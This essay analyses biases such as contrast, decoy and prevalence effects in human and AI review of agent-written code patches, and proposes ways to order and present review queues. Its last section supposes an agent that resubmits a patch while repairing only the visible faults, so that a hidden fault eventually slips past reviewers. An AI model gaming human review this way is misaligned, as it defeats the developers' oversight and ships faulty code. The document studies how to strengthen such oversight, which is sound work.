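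Some of that 6.4-point gap would appear even if no verdict affected the next. Every batch contains the same 30 proposals, so accepting a good one leaves fewer good ones among the other 29. If each verdict depended only on the proposal's own quality, this would produce a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points. The 95% interval for the observed gap is 3.9 to 8.9 points, which is above 3.4, so some of the gap is probably due to contrast, but that may be only half of it.

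### A history of rejections

The largest study appears to contradict these results. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) made 84,088 calls to 12 models, asking whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate, or whether a meal was healthy. Each item came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Temkit's summary describes a small shift towards the earlier answers, with a standardised effect of −0.17.

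But Temkit's formula and examples show the opposite for a history of rejections. After mostly "no" answers, the models said "no" 11.3 percentage points less often than in a fresh conversation. In one example, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected a rude comment all ten times in a fresh conversation, but approved it all ten times after mostly "no" answers.

The pattern is easier to see with every result converted into a change in "yes" answers, compared with a fresh conversation. The figures for borderline items come from the coefficients of Temkit's statistical model:

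| Earlier answers | All items | Borderline items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% "no" | +11.3 points | +20.7 points |
| Evenly split | +10.1 points | +16.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | +5.3 points | +3.9 points |

The models became more lenient on average after any history of judgments, and most lenient after a history of rejections. The headline figure of −0.17 doesn't show this because it averages changes in "no" answers with changes in "yes" answers.

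Comparing the first two rows gives something close to Δ, at 1.2 points for all items and 4.6 points for borderline ones. Approving a borderline item isn't necessarily a mistake, so these figures measure leniency rather than false approvals. The software also couldn't classify 7% of the answers as yes or no. Under the least favourable assumption about those answers, the standardised effect shrinks to −0.025.

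Models shifted more than twice as much on items where their answers had varied most across fresh conversations as on items where their answers had never varied. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 shifted about half as much as the much weaker GPT-4.1 Nano. Better models have since replaced GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 and may shift even less.

Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. The test can't show whether the position of earlier verdicts matters, although Temkit concludes that it doesn't. "No" answers fell by 36 to 39 points whether five mostly negative verdicts came at the start, came at the end or were spread through an otherwise balanced conversation of 50. But they fell by about as much, 37.5 points, when the same two models had seen 50 balanced verdicts, so the five mostly negative ones added almost nothing.

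In a separate experiment, three small models judged 21 items in one conversation, with their own earlier answers as the history. In the fixed order, the good items came first, then the borderline ones, then the bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% by the 14th position. The bad items began at about that point, so an accurate judge would have produced much the same curve, and the rise doesn't show a bias that feeds on itself. Temkit acknowledges this problem.

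Interleaving the items, so that good and bad ones alternated, removed the upward trend. But the answers then differed from those in fresh conversations by an average of 11.6 points, compared with 1.5 in the fixed order. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for every item where mistakes would be serious, and interleaving only where that is too expensive.

Fresh conversations may help with more than contrast. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) had models check work against a list of criteria, either one at a time or all together. Checking them together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more likely to say that a criterion was met, whether or not it was. GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model, changed less.

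### Adding an option to the list

A screening model may also have to pick the best of several patches, and a decoy among them could bias its choice. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* found the classic decoy effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models chose between two candidates, such as one nurse with six years of patient care and three of clinical decision-making, and another with the reverse. In almost every test, adding a decoy made the models more likely to choose the candidate it favoured. The exception was GPT-4's choice of a mechanical engineer, where the effect appeared only after the researchers changed the decoy's qualifications.

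A detailed warning with an example did not reliably reduce the effect. Candidates who were worse than both rivals had little influence. This is reassuring because most obviously bad patches are also worse than both rivals.

A larger and more recent test found a different pattern. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They fixed their hypotheses in advance and made 299,463 calls to the model. The texts were mostly customer requests, and the options were possible categories for them. For each text, they took the right category and the strongest wrong one, then added a third.

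Every kind of added option changed the odds between the first two, even options that received at most 0.1% of the probability. When the third option resembled the wrong category, the odds moved about 10% towards the right one, whereas a decoy effect would have made the wrong one more likely. If Jev had given the right category 60% and the wrong one 40%, these would become roughly 62% and 38% of their combined share. The new option drew support from the category it resembled, as similar candidates split a vote.

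This doesn't contradict the hiring result, because the added categories were similar to the wrong answer but not clearly worse versions of it. Rajput and colleagues leave true decoys to future work. The more useful finding for a review queue is that Jev's probabilities depend on what else is in the list. If a dashboard flags every patch that a similar model scores below 70%, adding or removing other patches could change which ones it flags.

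Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost eliminated the influence of the other options. But choosing the option with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often than asking Jev to choose from the list. Judging each patch alone may therefore make scores comparable across batches but make the model worse at finding the best patch within a batch.

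### Several errors in one paper

A blatant error in a proposal could also make a screening model miss a subtle one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by planting 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The errors ranged from a slightly misquoted value to percentages that add up to more than 100%. An altered copy of a paper usually contained four errors, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content, and their severity varied independently.

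Detection barely depended on the other errors in the copy:

| Worst of the other errors | Share of errors detected |
|---|---|
| Subtle | 47% |
| Clear | 50% |
| Blatant | 45% |

Only the last two rows have enough errors for a useful comparison. The difference between them was −4.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −11.8 to +1.2. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with a 10-point drop. Hollingworth's team found that an easy face reduced detection of a hard one in photographs by about that much.

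Every copy had several errors, so the benchmark can't show whether the mere presence of another error matters. Testing that would require copies with one error each, which Zubeldia and colleagues could not afford. They also used other AI models to decide whether a review had found an error. One of the researchers checked those decisions for one paper, without seeing the models' verdicts, and agreed with 96% of them.

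### What the reviewer no longer sees

These studies don't remove the obviously bad proposals and then measure how well people review the rest, so we can only infer how screening affects the reviewer.

An AI first pass would probably leave some obvious faults in the queue. On average, the more capable systems in the peer-review benchmark missed between 19% and 76% of blatant errors, depending on the field and type of error. The newest models may miss fewer. Even a perfect screen for obvious faults would involve a trade-off.

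Suppose an agent writes 100 patches, of which 40 are obviously bad, 12 are plausible but flawed and 48 are sound. If an AI first pass removes the 40 obviously bad ones, the share of faulty patches falls from 52% to 20%. The developer no longer sees the patches that could cause contrast, the gambler's fallacy or extra fatigue. But faults are now rarer, so the prevalence effect may lead the developer to miss more of the remaining ones, unless the developer was already leaving out the obviously bad patches when judging how common faults are.

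The balance depends partly on what else the screen catches. If the developer approves 40% of the flawed patches, an average of 4.8 of the 12 get through. A screen that removes only the obviously bad patches leaves all 12 in the queue, so any rise in the developer's false approval rate lets more of them through. A screen that also catches three of the 12 leaves nine, and the rate could then rise to 53% before more than 4.8 got through on average. This margin is smaller if the three include patches that the developer would have rejected anyway.

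Screening also hides how often the agent fails. Consider two days on which the agent writes 100 patches:

| | Ordinary day | Bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously bad, removed by the screen | 10 | 40 |
| Plausible but flawed | 10 | 20 |
| Sound | 80 | 40 |
| Flawed share of the patches the developer sees | 11% | 33% |

Every patch the developer sees looks reasonable on both days, but the odds that a patch is sound are 8 to 1 on the ordinary day and only 2 to 1 on the bad one. By the earlier formula for the best threshold, on the bad day the developer should reject a patch on evidence a quarter as strong. Forty broken patches in the queue would have been a clear warning, but the developer sees only the screened queue and so can't tell the two days apart.

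The warning is useful only if subtle faults tend to become more common when obvious ones do. If the 40 failures had a cause unrelated to the subtle faults, and someone has since fixed it, hiding them would do no harm.

A bad day is also when a screen that judges all the patches in one conversation rejects the most. If it shows the same contrast effect as the models in these experiments, it will then be most lenient with a doubtful patch. The developer would see that patch's good score, but not the 40 failures that may have raised it.

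## How should a review queue be ordered and presented?

Telling reviewers about the contrast effect is the easiest remedy, but when the German study-grant programme tried it in early 2023, evaluators' votes depended on the previous vote about as much as before. The programme had given workshop organisers a new briefing for evaluators that explained the effect, summarised Radbruch and Schiprowski's findings and suggested ways to counteract it.

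Radbruch and Schiprowski conclude that the briefing can't have halved the effect, but only their simplest before-and-after comparison supports this. When they also used earlier years as a control, the 95% interval ranged from strengthening the effect by about 7 percentage points to weakening it by about 5, which would remove most of the effect. A warning takes almost no effort, so a team may as well give one, but there is no evidence that it works.

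### Separating similar proposals

Similar neighbours produced the strongest contrast in the interviews, so Radbruch and Schiprowski simulated an order that keeps similar candidates apart. They used a *greedy algorithm*, which takes the best option available at each step and never goes back to change it. For a review queue, it could work like this:

1. Pick the first proposal at random.
2. For each remaining proposal, count the characteristics it shares with the last one placed, and subtract the number it shares with the one before that.
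3. Place the proposal with the lowest result next, and repeat until none are left.

Suppose the web shop's queue holds eight proposals:

| Proposal | Agent | Part of the shop | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Checkout | Repair |
| 2 | X | Checkout | Repair |
| 3 | X | Checkout | New feature |
| 4 | X | Search | Repair |
| 5 | Y | Checkout | New feature |
| 6 | Y | Search | New feature |
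| 7 | Y | Search | Repair |
| 8 | Y | Search | New feature |

If the algorithm starts with proposal 1, it puts 6 next, because 6 and 8 both share nothing with 1 and 6 has the lower number. Proposal 2 shares nothing with 6 and all three characteristics with 1, so it has the lowest result, 0 − 3 = −3, and goes third. Proposal 8 then gets −3 for the same reason and goes fourth. The full order is 1, 6, 2, 8, 3, 7, 5, 4. Neighbouring proposals share two characteristics in total in this order, compared with 12 in the original.

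In the simulation, this kind of reordering cut the dependence between successive votes by about 40%. Separating candidates by gender alone cut it by about 20%, and shuffling them at random left it unchanged. Radbruch and Schiprowski calculated these results by applying the effects they had measured for more and less similar neighbours to the new mix of neighbours. They did not test the new order in real interviews.

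They also counted only the influence of the candidate immediately before. In the example, proposal 2 no longer directly follows proposal 1, but it still resembles 1 more than 6. Associative recall implies that a reviewer will still partly compare it with 1, so some of the contrast may remain, coming from two places back instead of one.

The algorithm doesn't need ratings of the proposals' quality, so a tool could run it before anyone has opened them. For the same reason, it may put an absurd proposal straight before a subtly flawed one if the two have little else in common. No study of AI review has tested the algorithm.

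Its main drawback is that reviewers have to keep switching between subjects. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) describe their earlier survey of 1,355 developers about the alphabetical order in which most tools list the files in a code change. More than half said this order increased switching and contributed to fatigue, and many wanted tools to group related files. A queue could keep each proposal's files together and separate only the proposals. For machine-suggested labels, which take seconds to understand, switching should take very little effort.

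Any order also puts something last, where reviewers may be more likely to miss a problem. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 developers to review a change to five files, two of which contained a planted bug. Half the developers saw the two faulty files in swapped positions. The odds of finding one bug were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. For example, if 60% of developers found it in first place, about 35% would find it in last place. Position made no difference for the other bug.

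Rahman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 330,343 real code changes. Bug fixes later touched 56.7% of the files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position. The gap is small, and other differences between early and late files may explain part of it.

If one proposal could do far more damage than the rest, it seems best to put it first, when the reviewer is fresh and hasn't yet rejected anything in that session. This is an inference from the interview and code-review studies, and it assumes that someone can tell which proposal is the most dangerous from the type of request, such as a change to a live database.

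### Random order and second reviewers

A random order spreads the bias evenly across proposals but barely reduces the total. Suppose one of eight proposals is absurd, and reviewers are 10 percentage points more likely to approve whatever comes next. In a fixed order, the same proposal always follows it and gets the full 10 points. In a random order, each of the other seven has a one-in-eight chance of coming next, so each gains 1.25 points on average. The total is 8.75 points, which is below 10 only because the absurd proposal sometimes comes last.

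Random order is still useful because it prevents the order in which an agent submits its requests from consistently favouring one of them, and because it makes the effect easier to measure.

Adding a second reviewer helps more if the two see the proposals in different orders. Suppose an absurd proposal adds a point to the score of whichever proposal comes next. If both reviewers use the same order, that proposal's average score is a full point too high. If the second reviewer works through the queue backwards, the absurd proposal raises the score of a different proposal, and each of the two averages is only half a point too high.

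The gain is smaller when both reviewers have to approve a patch. Suppose each normally approves a certain flawed patch 40% of the time, or 50% right after the absurd one, and they decide independently. Both approve the flawed patch 25% of the time if it follows the absurd one for both reviewers, 20% if for only one, and 16% if for neither. If both use the same random order in a queue of eight, the patch has a one-in-eight chance of the 25% case and no chance of the 20% case. Reversing the order for one reviewer rules out the 25% case but creates a two-in-eight chance of the 20% case. This mainly prevents the worst case, since the average rate of false approvals falls by only about 0.1 percentage points.

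*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) found no benefit from having two experts check each batch in opposite orders, though the purpose was to counter tiredness. The trial covered breast X-rays from almost 1.2 million women in England. The experts detected cancer in 0.87% of women when they used the same order and 0.88% when they used opposite orders, and they disagreed about equally often in both groups.

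The trial provides little evidence about contrast effects. There was less than one cancer for every three batches, so very few women's X-rays came straight after an obvious case. In most centres, the software also let the second expert see the first expert's decision, so the two readings weren't always independent.

Adding reviewers reduces the influence of previous proposals only slowly. In Radbruch and Schiprowski's simulation, halving the previous candidates' influence on the final decision took about ten independent interviews per candidate, compared with the usual three. The average effect of independent influences shrinks roughly with the square root of their number, so halving it takes about four times as many. Few teams could assign ten reviewers to each patch.

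Second reviews take less time if they are limited to cases where contrast is most likely to have mattered. Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest flagging assessments that followed an unusually strong or weak candidate and that decided the outcome. A review tool could similarly flag approvals that come straight after an obvious rejection, or scores that change a lot after a statistical correction for order.

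The flag adds more work when more of the patches in the queue are obviously bad, which is also when reviewers need it most. If ten of 100 patches are obviously bad and the order is random, about nine of the other patches will come right after one of them. If 40 are obviously bad, about 24 will.

### One at a time or side by side

When a queue shows one patch at a time, reviewers don't see other patches beside it, but they still remember the previous one. They also lose comparisons that might expose a fault. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein call showing options one at a time *separate evaluation* and showing them together *joint evaluation*, and review many studies in which people's preferences changed between the two.

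*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) proposes that when people see one option alone, attributes that are easy to judge without a comparison can count for more than important ones that are harder to judge. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a set of 24 intact pieces more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. When they saw both sets side by side, they preferred the larger one. A later replication, *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better"*, was mostly successful.

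A code reviewer can easily judge how tidy a patch is without seeing another one. But if the patch handles 14 unusual cases, the reviewer will find it harder to tell whether that is enough, unless another patch handles 20. Reviewing patches separately could therefore help a tidy patch with a hidden gap get accepted. A developer who compares two patches side by side might notice that they treat a repeated discount code differently, and discover that one applies the discount twice.

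Joint evaluation has drawbacks besides decoys. Weaver and Garcia found in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information* that people average the parts of a bundle when they judge it alone but add them when they compare bundles. A good repair with three mediocre extras might therefore look worse than the plain repair when each appears alone, but better when they appear together. If so, side-by-side review would favor padded proposals. According to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, products that people already considered better than average seemed less attractive in joint evaluation, so two sound patches might each look worse when shown together.

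A sensible compromise is for the reviewer to approve or reject each patch separately, then compare the approved ones. The reviewer should be free to withdraw an approval during the comparison, and to reject all the patches. This requires a second look at the approved patches. The recommendation is an inference from consumer research, and no study of AI review appears to have tested the sequence.

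### Asking for reasons

There is better evidence for written reasons, from an experiment where people judged a batch of AI outputs. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in a data science course each wrote a short research proposal. The researchers then instructed GPT-4.1, now well out of date, to suggest four sound revisions and four flawed ones to each proposal. The flaws were a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and an unsuitable structure.

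Students saw all eight suggestions at once. The main comparison involved 129 students, whom the researchers had assigned at random to accept or reject each suggestion either with or without a written reason:

| | Flawed suggestions accepted | Sound suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 65% | 81% |
| Reason required | 41% | 86% |

Students who had to give reasons became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just stricter. They clearly approved fewer suggestions with each of the four flaws. They also approved more sound suggestions, though that rise could be chance. When each group is treated as a single reviewer, *d′* rises from about 0.5 to 1.3.

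Asking for a separate decision on each suggestion didn't seem to stop students from accepting everything by itself. About 31% of students who made eight separate decisions without giving reasons accepted everything, compared with 32% of students who had a button for accepting everything at once. When students had to give reasons, 16% still accepted everything.

Students often gave shallow reasons for their decisions, such as "worth adding", and some rejected a flawed suggestion without finding its flaw. Of those who rejected the fabricated theory, 18 objected only that it contradicted or didn't suit their argument, while 14 questioned whether it was true. A reviewer who rejects a patch for the wrong reason may approve the next version with the fault still in it.

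Writing reasons also took longer. Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions was about five minutes with reasons and two minutes without. Tao and colleagues can't tell whether the benefit came from the writing itself, the extra time, or the hint that some suggestions deserved doubt. Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than current models would normally produce, and the exercise didn't count towards a grade.

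Tao and colleagues showed every student four sound and four flawed suggestions together. Because they didn't vary the companions, the experiment can't show whether written reasons reduce Δ. Writing reasons might reduce it by making reviewers look at the proposal itself, but it might also encourage comparisons such as "better than the last one", which is easy to write and irrelevant to whether the proposal is good enough. A review form could prevent this by asking which requirement the proposal meets and how the reviewer checked it. It should ask for a reason for both yes and no answers, as Tao and colleagues did, so that neither takes more work.

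Reviewers may resent having to write reasons. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three other ways to make people think before following an AI's advice: deciding first without it, waiting 30 seconds for it, or having to click to see it. The 199 participants replaced ingredients in photographed meals with alternatives lower in carbohydrates. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Written reasons therefore make most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse, and least sense for hundreds of harmless permission prompts.

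### Written criteria and reference examples

Fixed criteria give reviewers something other than the last proposal to judge against, but they don't remove contrast by themselves. Contrast appeared in both the grant programme, which had a list of criteria, and the consulting company, which had trained interviewers and a standardised set of scores. Criteria should work better when they leave little to judgment. Reviewers can still judge "handles errors well" by comparing proposals, but a developer can test "charges the customer only once if the payment request arrives twice".

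Reference examples might help with qualities that can't be worded so exactly. If associative recall is right, an example that a reviewer has just looked at should take some of the weight that would otherwise go to the last failure. In the earlier model, a bad failure lowered the comparison standard to 3.0, so a patch of quality 6 had a judged quality of 6.6 and passed the threshold of 6.5. Suppose the tool first shows an example at the threshold, with quality 6.5, and it takes half the weight. The standard then rises to 4.75, the judged quality falls to 6.25, and the reviewer rejects the patch.

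The example should resemble the proposal, or it won't come to mind as a comparison. It should also be of borderline quality, because an excellent example would make acceptable proposals look poor. Teams would have to prepare examples for each type of work and update them as standards change. The prediction comes from the memory model, and no study of AI review has tested it.

### Breaks

Breaks can reduce contrast, but only if they are long. In the grant interviews, a gap of an hour or more halved the previous candidate's influence. Reviewers will rarely wait an hour after each absurd patch, but they can often postpone a difficult decision until after lunch or the next morning.

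Breaks also change how strict people are. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used data from the trial of reversed orders to follow experts through long sessions. Experts called back 4.66% of women for more tests at the start of a session, but only 3.24% by the 200th woman since their last break, with no detectable fall in the share of cancers they caught. A break of 20 minutes or more partly restored the higher rate.

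In breast screening, experts called more women back after a short break, which mostly meant more false alarms. Reviewers might likewise reject more patches for a while after a break. The breast-screening researchers recommend letting experts choose the length of their own sessions. They also describe an airport study in which screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes.

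These were trained professionals, and the breast-screening experts each read at least 5,000 cases a year. The testers who approved Claude Code's permission prompts caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, so uninterrupted work may suit them less.

Putting another case between two proposals weakened contrast more than a pause did, so a tool could place a routine proposal after an obvious failure and before a doubtful patch. But Dissanayake's team found hints in their coding experiment that people catch fewer silent defects when a correct task comes in between, so teams should test this ordering before relying on it.

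### Planted faults

Airports test screeners with fake threats because real ones are rare. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that software adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Many countries require this. When a screener spots the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Airports use the results mainly to train screeners and to identify those who need more training.

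Planted targets can also improve detection directly, at least in the laboratory. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Students found more of these T's, without more false alarms, when the researchers added 50 displays with a T to 250 ordinary ones and told students afterwards where the added T was.

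The benefit didn't spread to other targets. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding T's in the ordinary displays, but not O's. Eye-tracking in a third experiment suggested that planted targets guided people's eyes towards similar shapes but didn't make them look at more of the display. A final experiment suggested that planted targets work by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback was not the main cause of the improvement.

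If review works the same way, planting absurd proposals would mostly help reviewers catch other absurd proposals. It would also add bad proposals to the queue, and the contrast with them could make subtle faults harder to catch. Planted proposals should therefore contain the subtle faults that reviewers tend to miss. These proposals take more effort to write and have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that some airport images look artificial, which could make the system less effective.

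Right after the decision, the tool should show the reviewer that the fault was planted, so that they don't blame the agent for it. Contrast may still occur because the reviewer will remember the flawed proposal, so the next item shouldn't be a high-stakes request.

Planted proposals also take up reviewers' time. In the first laboratory experiment, one display in six was planted, which raised the share of displays containing a target from 10% to 25%. Code reviewers would probably not tolerate so many fakes, and nobody seems to have tested whether a much smaller share would work for AI proposals.

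### Resubmission after rejection

Contrast should be strongest when an agent sends back a repaired version of a patch the reviewer has just rejected. The old version is both the most recent item and the most similar one, so under associative recall it gets nearly all the weight. The new version can also seem like a concession, as in the door-in-the-face effect. But the reviewer has good reason to expect an improvement, because the agent has had a chance to fix the fault. A rise in approvals after resubmission is a problem only if reviewers are approving patches with other faults.

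Reviewing something else before the new version should weaken the comparison with the old one. The reviewer could then check the whole patch against all the criteria again before looking at the list of changes. This takes longer than checking only the repair, but it can catch faults elsewhere in the patch.

A different reviewer wouldn't have the rejected version in mind, but they would have to learn the task from the beginning and wouldn't know what the first reviewer objected to. The tool could show the first reviewer's objection after the new reviewer records a decision, and let them change an approval to a rejection.

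Repeated submissions may be a bigger danger than contrast. Suppose an agent keeps repairing visible faults but never the hidden one, and reviewers approve each version 40% of the time. If they judge each version on its own, there is a 78% chance that they approve the hidden fault within three attempts. If contrast raises the approval rate to 50% for the second and third versions, the chance rises to 85%. Most of the risk comes from resubmitting the same fault, so the tool should show how many versions reviewers have already rejected and ask a second person for a full review after two or three rejections.
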